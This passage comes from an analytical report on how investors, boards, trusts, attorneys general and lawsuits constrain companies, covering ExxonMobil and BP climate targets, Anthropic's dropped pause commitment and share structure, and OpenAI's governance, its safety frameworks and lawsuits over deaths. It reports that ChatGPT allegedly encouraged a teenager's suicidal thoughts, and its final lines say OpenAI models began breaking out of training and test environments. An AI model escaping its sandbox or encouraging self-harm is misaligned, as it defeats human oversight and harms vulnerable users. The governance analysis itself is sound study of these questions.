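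A second change would make it harder to win a vote on a proposal that the company leaves off its proxy card. Today, if an investor raises such a proposal at the meeting and has asked enough other shareholders for support, the company generally cannot use the proxies it holds to vote against it. The new rule would let the company do so for every shareholder who had not ticked a box to refuse. Most shareholders who returned the company's card without thinking about the question would then be counted as voting against the proposal.

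The SEC estimates that abolishing Rule 14a-8 would save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal. In *Lobby Day*, a guide for people lobbying Congress, the shareholder advocate McRitchie (2026) objects that the commission put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. He cites research in which companies' shares rose by 1.3% after a proposal on corporate governance passed. For a big company, that rise is worth far more than $49,000, but the research concerns governance, so it does not show that climate proposals bring companies more money than they cost.

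State treasurers have defended Rule 14a-8 as an "early-warning system" (*Investors Mobilize to Defend Rule 14a-8*, 2026). ExxonMobil's history gives this some support, since the 2017 climate vote and the 2020 protest votes against directors came before the 2021 board contest. Without the rule, investors could still nominate directors or talk to companies privately, but they would lose the cheapest way to find out whether other shareholders agree with them. That includes agreement on AI, which recent proposals at Alphabet and Meta have addressed.

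The public could comment until 20 November 2026. As of 1 December the SEC had not adopted the proposal, so Rule 14a-8 was still in force, but the commission could hold a final vote before most companies' annual meetings in 2027.

### Promises that cost little to keep

ExxonMobil has kept its climate promises better than BP has. It has not weakened the 2030 targets it announced in 2021 and expects to meet all of them in 2026, four years early, according to S&P Global's *ExxonMobil to moderate low-carbon investments, conditional on policy support* (2025). The targets require the company to cut greenhouse gas emissions, methane leaks and flaring per unit of output. It can do much of this by maintaining its equipment and capturing gas that it can then sell. Like BP's and Shell's operational targets, ExxonMobil's do not require it to sell less oil.

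If ExxonMobil meets the targets in 2026, they will require no further improvement just as it plans to increase its output by 22% over the next four years. Because they are intensity targets, its total emissions could then rise without breaching them. BP abandoned its production target but still produced less in 2024 than in 2019. This decline does not make BP's broken pledge a success, because BP lost its Rosneft stake and sold other assets, but it does mean that a count of broken promises would rank the two companies misleadingly. ExxonMobil's targets have lasted because they cost it little, so they do not show that it would forgo profitable oil to keep a promise.

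## Anthropic's dropped pause commitment and its stock-market listing

In September 2023 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, promised to stop training or releasing more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. This promise could have cost the company a great deal, unlike ExxonMobil's climate targets, which ExxonMobil could keep because they cost it little. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, almost nine months before it sold shares to the public.

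### The promise of 2023

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework any developer published. Anthropic modelled it on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) matched a set of dangerous abilities with the safeguards a model with those abilities would need. Anthropic placed its 2023 models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

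Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training, delay releases, or both, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level. It would test a model each time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It wanted the tests to give a warning sixfold in effective computing power before the model became dangerous, so that a model that narrowly avoided a warning in one round of tests should still be safe at the next.

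If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the warning was real. If it was, training would resume only once the safeguards for storing the model securely were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford to pause. Its business partners would keep access to the models they already had.

The 2023 policy's one exception was for an "extreme emergency", in which Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions. In its example, a rogue state's reckless AI development made a global catastrophe imminent, and AI could help with the defence. Anthropic would consult governments first and explain its decision publicly as far as it could.

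Ordinary competition did not qualify. In a footnote on measuring risk, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' language models pose a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

### How the exception grew

Anthropic reversed that position in October 2024. A footnote in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. To use this exception, it would have to acknowledge how high the total risk was and press the US government to regulate.

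A careless competitor was enough to trigger the new exception, provided its actions posed a serious risk to the world. The exception no longer required an emergency, a rogue state or consultation with governments. Yet Anthropic opened the same document by calling it a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, and the exception did not appear until page 12.

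The table compares the main clauses.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | The same, but it can use temporary safeguards first | In two situations that depend on its competitors |
| What careless competitors change | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic has no duty to delay |
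| Preparing its finances for a pause | Promised | Not promised | Not promised |
| Regular assessment | Every 3 months, or after a fourfold increase in computing power | Every 6 months, or after a fourfold increase | A report every 3–6 months |
| Who approves changes to the policy | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same | The same |

Anthropic did not mention in its changelog for version 2.0 that it had deleted its promise about finances. The deletion matters because a company that has not saved money for a pause will find it harder to choose one.

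Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. In May, it narrowed the range of insiders whose thefts its ASL-3 security had to prevent, arguing that theft by a few employees hardly affected the risk. It activated ASL-3 for the first time that same month, so it met an expensive commitment when it fell due, but only after making part of it easier.

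### What version 3.0 requires

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, including automatic filters that block dangerous requests, whatever its competitors do. But security strong enough to stop well-resourced governments from stealing a model is now only a recommendation. When Anthropic introduced these recommendations, it wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

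Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models. Version 3.0 defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It can stop waiting if it loses its lead.
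- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model while two rivals with weak safeguards are a month behind. Version 3.0 would not require Anthropic to delay, because neither promise applies when it has no clear lead and its rivals are not safe. Yet an unsafe release is most tempting in a close race against careless competitors. The 2023 policy would have required a pause if Anthropic's own safeguards were not ready.

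Anthropic must still publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing what its models can do, how it protects them, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The report also covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, usually decide whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

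Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals such as better security research and central records of all important AI development. The company grades its own progress and can change the goals, though it says it will try not to lower them just because it is failing to meet them.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where it had not promised to pause. Outsiders could hardly show that it had broken this commitment, because they cannot see whether it considered pausing. Later that month it strengthened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

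The July revision, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), cut the required audience for completely unredacted Risk Reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees. It also narrowed the definition of highly capable models. If AI tools made research much faster but other problems slowed it by the same amount, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because overall progress would not have accelerated.

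### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued mainly that if it paused while competitors continued, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and a company that had stopped could no longer carry out safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise because of consequences it expected, whereas BP kept its production target until high oil prices had made that expensive.

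In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. First, it had hoped that governments would act once models became visibly dangerous, but American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Second, some of the strongest safeguards were beyond any single company; it cited the research organization RAND, which had judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

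The third reason was that the thresholds were much vaguer in practice than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time they ended, Anthropic had more powerful models.

If a threshold is vague and crossing it might force a developer to pause, its staff also have an incentive to conclude that the model is still just below it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, made this argument for the change, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

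On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy updates that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a more demanding one.

Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to make a convincing case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals, but would not have automatically led to a pause. Anthropic had already published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6, so it was not simply avoiding the work. Still, it withdrew the requirement just as it was becoming likely to apply, and Anthropic itself had been responsible for deciding whether it applied.

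### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Critics can point out that, according to Williams and Freund of the research organization GovAI, many people took the pause commitment as binding and Anthropic did not correct them. If the company let a convenient misunderstanding stand for more than two years, people have less reason to trust its new promises.

In its defence, Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, followed its own procedure for doing so, and announced the change openly. The policy's published versions show no case in which it released a model when the text then in force required a pause, so on a strict reading it kept the commitment until it withdrew it.

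Under that reading, a company has to do very little to keep its promise. If a developer can cancel a promise whenever it is about to matter, customers and governments cannot rely on it, even if the developer never technically breaks it. Anthropic's pause commitment was therefore not durable. The company weakened the wording in 2024 and removed it in 2026, and nobody outside the company could enforce the commitment.

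Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but reached a more favourable view of it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind; keep the promise but use the exception in the footnote, which would encourage it to understate how much risk its own models added; or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise the company would not honour.

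They also valued the Risk Reports because no other developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Anthropic had also not lowered any safeguard already in use.

But they worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a strong public signal that the danger was real, while a report in which Anthropic admits high risk and justifies the release anyway would attract far less attention. They also noted that Anthropic still writes its own reports and chooses its own goals, and that outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic could, for example, have promised a minimum budget for the roadmap whatever its competitors did.

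Their preference for honesty depends on Anthropic having been unlikely to pause, which Williams and Freund believed and the footnote supports. But even a promise that a company would probably break can influence it. Breaking it openly would bring bad publicity and might anger employees, so managers have some reason to prepare the safeguards in time. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build better filters against biological weapons. The roadmap may have a similar effect, but missing a listed goal does a company less harm than breaking a promise to stop.

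Anthropic's decision could also weaken other companies' safety commitments. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, many of them based on Anthropic's. They can now cite its example if they want to drop their own pause commitments, without having to issue Risk Reports like Anthropic's.

### Investors and competitors before the listing

Public shareholders cannot have forced Anthropic to drop the commitment, because the company had no public shareholders at the time. It submitted a confidential draft of its share prospectus to the SEC on 1 June, more than three months after version 3.0 took effect (Anthropic, 2026). It may already have been preparing to list in February, and a company that expects to sell shares has a reason to remove promises that would worry buyers. But Anthropic's published reasons do not mention a listing, and competition alone would have given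 it a reason to drop the commitment.

Private investors had more opportunity to apply pressure. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed publicly, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus by Mowshowitz (2026). Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which predates the filing, estimates that Amazon alone had committed up to $33 billion, some of it conditional on milestones.

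These investors had few votes. Preferred shareholders elected only one of seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who studied the company's charter. The investors' agreements with Anthropic are private and may have given them other rights. Their influence probably came mainly from the next round of funding, which Anthropic needed to buy computing power.

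Investors' influence is hard to separate from competition. Training a leading model is so expensive that a developer has to keep raising money, and investors are more likely to provide it if the developer is keeping up with its rivals. Investors therefore don't have to ask a developer to drop a pause commitment, because its managers can see that a long pause would make the next funding round harder. No published evidence shows that Amazon or any other investor asked Anthropic to drop its commitment. Competition is the better-supported explanation, because Anthropic gave it as its reason and wrote it into the policy.

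### Who controls Anthropic now

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading was due to begin on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The company sold about 956 million new shares, raising roughly $79 billion before fees. Existing shareholders sold another 24 million.

The buyers received very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the SEC in October, sets out five classes of shares.

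| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
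| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' 50.1% lets them elect every director the trust does not choose. They keep this power even if they sell or give away most of their ordinary shares, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing new ones. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their single Class F share follows the split among Class A votes. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

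The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic. In October 2026 its trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; the national security expert Richard Fontaine; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. The trustees choose their own successors.

The trust's directors could outvote the founders and stop a dangerous release, or even replace the chief executive, but only if the trust had filled enough of its board seats, which it had not always done. In early October it was entitled to four of seven directors but had only three, according to loops. If those three had disagreed with the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have had the deciding vote.

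Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can also overrule the trust if employees support them. Once enough founders have left, the trust would largely control the company. Before the listing, the charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust without its consent, but the trust's own agreement was not public and may have provided one.

Employees can influence a company's decisions even without a formal vote. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him four days later after a staff revolt and investor pressure. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) uses that episode to ask who could refuse when safety and profit conflict at Anthropic. Anthropic's employees also own shares, so a pause that lowered the share price would cost them money. Some might support a pause anyway, since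 many AI researchers worry about the risks, but the trust could not count on their support.

Anthropic is also incorporated in Delaware as a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty protects directors who choose a pause from the complaint that they should have maximized profit, but it does not require them to pause. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so a member of the public who thought a model too dangerous could not.

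Anthropic's structure prevents the kind of investor pressure that changed BP and ExxonMobil. Even if a fund like Elliott bought 5% of Anthropic and persuaded every other public shareholder to support it, the founders would still outvote them. Investors who want more caution also could not replace a single director through a campaign like Engine No. 1's without the founders or the trust, and a shareholder proposal to restore the pause commitment could not win a majority against the founders.

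Investors can still sell their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might value the company less because of its public purpose. A fall in the share price would reduce the founders' wealth, since each owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which weakens their incentive to keep the price up but doesn't remove it. A lower price would also make it more expensive to pay staff in shares or raise more money.

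### Can a guardian overrule investors?

Fried and Reiter examine whether a company can protect its mission by appointing guardians who can override investors. Such guardians could help with AI because a pause costs investors money, while most of the people the pause protects own no shares. A guardian with no stake in the profits can give those people's interests more weight.

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is a precedent. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed on an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever responded the next year by selling the brand's Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling ice cream there. The independent board sued, failed to get a court order stopping the deal, and later settled.

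The independent board had authority over the mission, but Unilever owned the business and could sell part of it. Anthropic's trust has more power because it chooses most of the directors of the whole company. Outside investors could not sell a division or dismiss the chief executive over the directors' objections. If the danger comes from impatient public shareholders, the structure should work fairly well.

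The trust offers less protection if the founders want to go ahead with a release. They run the company day to day and supply much of the information the trustees receive. Since April 2026 Anthropic has had to brief the trust regularly and let it request outside reviews, which makes the trust less dependent on the managers' account. But a trustee who disagrees with a release normally has to act through directors. Replacing directors takes time, and a new model may be on sale within weeks.

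The trustees also have no pause commitment left to enforce. Under the old policy, they could have told the board that the company was breaking its own rule. Now they would have to argue from Anthropic's general purpose, and the founders could reply that staying ahead of less careful competitors serves that purpose better than pausing. Anthropic had to consult the trust before removing the commitment but did not need its approval. The trust could have appointed directors who opposed the change, but there is no public sign that it tried.

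Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds fit that description, although Stubbs advises the US government on scientific questions of national security. Such a trust may be good at noticing misconduct or conflicts of interest, but it would have to rely heavily on outside experts to judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

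### How much revenue a pause would put at risk

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, according to the amended prospectus described by Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of it. At least $13.6 billion in one quarter therefore depended on recent releases:

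$17.0 billion × 0.80 = $13.6 billion

A pause would put this revenue at risk, but Anthropic would lose only part of it. If it stopped releasing new models, customers could keep paying for the existing ones, as its 2023 policy described. They would leave gradually as competitors released better models, though some would stay because switching is inconvenient. A pause that required Anthropic to withdraw a model already on sale would cost much more.

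If customers responsible for a fifth of the exposed revenue moved to competitors during a three-month pause, Anthropic would lose about $2.7 billion, or 16% of its quarterly revenue. With costs unchanged, its operating loss for the quarter would rise from $567 million to about $3.3 billion. The one-fifth share is an assumption, and the real share would depend on the length of the pause and on whether competitors paused too.

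The calculation also leaves out growth. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 45% between the second and third quarters. Had that growth continued, revenue would have reached about $24.7 billion in the next quarter, so a pause that kept every existing customer but stopped all growth would still cost $7.7 billion in revenue.

Anthropic could afford a short pause. It had $131 billion on hand when it filed for its listing, not counting the $79 billion from the listing itself. A pause might also save money. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing power, and it would need less of some of that if it were training fewer models.

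A long pause would be much harder to afford. Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion on computing power, more than four times its cash after the listing, and it can pay for this only if revenue keeps growing quickly. In 2023 it promised to arrange its finances for a pause, but it has since made plans that depend on not needing a long one. Because its competitors face similar costs, a pause that also applied to them would put less of this revenue at risk.

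### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning against it. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pause commitment. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

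Some signatories wanted AI development to slow down, while others wanted it to speed up. They could agree that Anthropic's conduct did not match its warnings without agreeing on what it should do instead, so the number of signatures does not measure support for a pause.

The prospectus gives the accusation some support. Mowshowitz reads it as showing that using AI to build better AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to investors. Like Shell's 2020 warning about its net-zero ambition, a cautious prospectus lowers the risk of lawsuits, but it also gives shareholders reason not to expect expensive sacrifices.

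Anthropic had already argued in February that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. Amodei has since called for laws that would slow every frontier developer. That is consistent with the company's argument, but it leaves the decision to governments that have so far been reluctant to impose a pause. If the trust's directors agree, the founders have enough votes to restore the 2023 commitment even if every public shareholder objects, so investors' voting power does not prevent them from doing so.

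## OpenAI under state attorneys general and lawsuits

Unlike at Anthropic, state officials have a special say in who controls OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, because it began in 2015 as a charity. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the two states' chief legal officers, used their power over charities to set conditions on OpenAI's structure. One of OpenAI's founders has also sued it, as have families who blame ChatGPT for a relative's death.

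### Why Delaware and California had power over OpenAI

A charity has no owners who can sue when its directors misuse its money. The people it serves usually cannot sue either, so American states rely mainly on their attorneys general to hold directors accountable. OpenAI incorporated as a nonprofit in Delaware, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work) benefits everyone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets there, even if they incorporated in another state.

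OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money from investors. It later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of that business, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. The following April, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, although it told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions".

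Jennings credits the change to pressure from her and Bonta. They had strong leverage because they could ask a court to block the restructuring. Part of an investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of 2025, so a long court fight could have cost OpenAI billions of dollars even if it had won.

### The conditions of October 2025

The restructuring turned the for-profit business into a public benefit corporation and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of it. The foundation also received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. The table shows the main conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings secured most of them too.

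| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Applies only while the foundation holds its special Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to keep them |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, and no financial interests | OpenAI has not published how it defines a safety issue |
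| Safety and Security Committee | This foundation committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allow it | Its members are part-time directors |
| Separate boards | The committee's chair and, within a year, one other director sit only on the foundation's board | All the other directors can sit on both boards |
| Notice | 21 days' warning before the foundation agrees to a change of control or mission, weaker Class N rights, or a headquarters outside California | The attorney general has no explicit veto |
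| Reporting | A public report every year and regular meetings with the attorney general | The agreement does not list safety topics for the report |

California's attorney general can take a dispute over these conditions to the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. The agreement applies only to OpenAI and the attorney general, so an employee or customer who thought a release unsafe could not rely on it in court. Delaware's announcement does not name a court, but Jennings required the conditions in return for not objecting to the restructuring, and she can act for the charity's beneficiaries. The safety committee's approval right comes from a private contract between the foundation and the company, so the foundation would normally have to enforce it.

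The two states can therefore enforce rules about who makes safety decisions and which interests those people consider. The states did not require OpenAI to keep any particular safety threshold or to pause when a model crosses one. If the directors approved a dangerous model, an attorney general would have to show that they had put money before the mission. That would be difficult, because a director can sincerely believe that releasing a model early serves humanity.

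The best public check on the conditions comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates who opposed the restructuring. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no resistance. It had caused other delays by asking for more information. His testimony weakens an objection from Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But Kolter did not explain why the committee wanted the delays, so outsiders cannot tell how much it was willing to make the company give up.

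The coalition also found no sign that the committee had its own staff. In early September 2026, nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI had not yet named the second separate director it had promised to name by late October. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

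OpenAI's foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust because it appoints all of the company's directors rather than a majority. Unlike the trust, it also owns shares in the company, which were worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. A long pause could reduce the value of those shares and leave the foundation with less money for its grants. Fried and Reiter's question about whether a guardian can overrule investors is harder to answer for the foundation because it is also one of OpenAI's largest investors.

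### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had already tried once to use its power over the company, on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal right to do this. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and investors could not vote the directors out.

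Within three days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Many employees expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not force employees to stay or Microsoft to keep supporting the company. If they had refused to reinstate him, they might have controlled a company with few employees.

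The directors gave almost no explanation for the dismissal and did not connect it to a dangerous model, so the crisis does not show that employees would revolt against every safety decision. Employees might accept a pause if the board explained the danger and kept managers they trusted. But the 2025 conditions mostly preserve powers that the board already had in 2023, which proved insufficient then. The main addition is a role for two attorneys general, whose authority does not depend on the goodwill of OpenAI's staff or investors.

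### Lawsuits over deaths

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and Altman. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation. Seven more lawsuits followed in California that November, four of them over deaths. In December the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of the son who killed her.

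The families mainly rely on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. They argue that ChatGPT's design was defective because OpenAI could have made it end or redirect dangerous conversations, and that the company failed to warn users of the risk. They also allege that OpenAI was negligent, meaning it did not take reasonable care, and that it engaged in unfair business practices under California law.

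OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. AI companies can also argue that a chatbot's answers are speech protected by the US Constitution rather than a product.

The most important early ruling on that argument came in a case against another company, Character.AI. A Florida mother had sued it and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families. The settlements set no precedent, so the main legal questions remained open. None of the lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT had reached trial by then. On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued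 OpenAI and Altman for deceptive practices and harm to the state's residents.

On the day the Raines filed the first lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It announced parental controls a week later and released them on 29 September 2025. ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety* page lists further protections for teenagers dated 30 October.

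The timing suggests that the Raine lawsuit at least hastened the parental controls, but OpenAI was also under pressure from Bonta and Jennings. On 5 September 2025, while they were deciding whether to approve its restructuring, they wrote to the company about the deaths. Their agreements with OpenAI that October required it to keep reducing risks to teenagers. The lawsuits may therefore have influenced OpenAI partly by giving the attorneys general a reason to press it.

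These changes protect individual users, but there is little sign that the lawsuits have improved protection against catastrophic risk. A family can point to a victim and a record of the conversations, so it can argue that the company caused the harm much more easily than Milieudefensie could in its climate case against Shell. Nobody can sue for wrongful death over a biological attack that has not happened. If one did happen, the damages could exceed everything the developer owned, so the threat of liability would deter the developer less than the size of the harm would justify.

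The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for its GPT-4o model into a week to launch before a Google product. If a jury punished a developer for rushing its tests, other developers would have a reason to test more carefully for every kind of risk.

### What the Musk verdict settled

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, sued it in 2024. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had "looted" the charity to build a business (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Musk owned a competing developer, xAI, so he stood to gain commercially if he won.

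On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The verdict removed a threat to OpenAI's restructuring and to its planned stock-market listing, which its finance chief has told employees will happen in 2027 or sooner. But the verdict was based on a three-year time limit, and the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose (Fortune, 2026) or whether Microsoft had helped it do so (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The case therefore gives other developers no precedent for abandoning a founding promise.

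The attorneys general had more effect on OpenAI's structure than Musk's lawsuit did, partly because they intervened before the restructuring and could bargain over its terms. But the lawsuit produced useful evidence, since Kolter and Taylor testified at the trial about the foundation's role.

### How the Preparedness Framework changed

OpenAI, rather than the attorneys general or the courts, sets its safety thresholds. It does so in its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023 and replaced in April 2025.

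| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; models acting autonomously | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| When OpenAI can release a model | If safeguards reduce its risk to medium or below | If safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risks of a model at the high level |
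| When OpenAI can keep developing a model | If its risk after safeguards is high or below | If safeguards during development sufficiently minimize the risks of a model at the critical level |
| If a rival is careless | No exception | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |

The newer version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the company more discretion. OpenAI now has to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient, instead of assigning each model a risk score after applying them, as the old version required. Under the framework, a group of senior staff makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

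The clause about rivals applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had changed before making any adjustment, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Competition is the most likely explanation for the clause, as it is for Anthropic's similar exception six months earlier. California had not yet passed its law on frontier safety frameworks, so OpenAI was not responding to that.

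California's law influenced what OpenAI published next. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, describes how the company complies with that law and the EU's Code of Practice. California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less in those documents.

Not For Private Gain considers the new document a diluted version of the Preparedness Framework. The new document mostly covers models OpenAI has released to the public, and it says the company "may" seek outside input where the framework provides for outside testing. It also lacks the framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level. OpenAI replies that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires. Both descriptions can be true, in which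 case OpenAI has left some of its strongest commitments out of the document it wrote for regulators.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's commitments became harder to keep in the summer of 2026, when its models began breaking out of the environments it used to train and test them.

| When | What OpenAI paused | Why |
|---|---|---|
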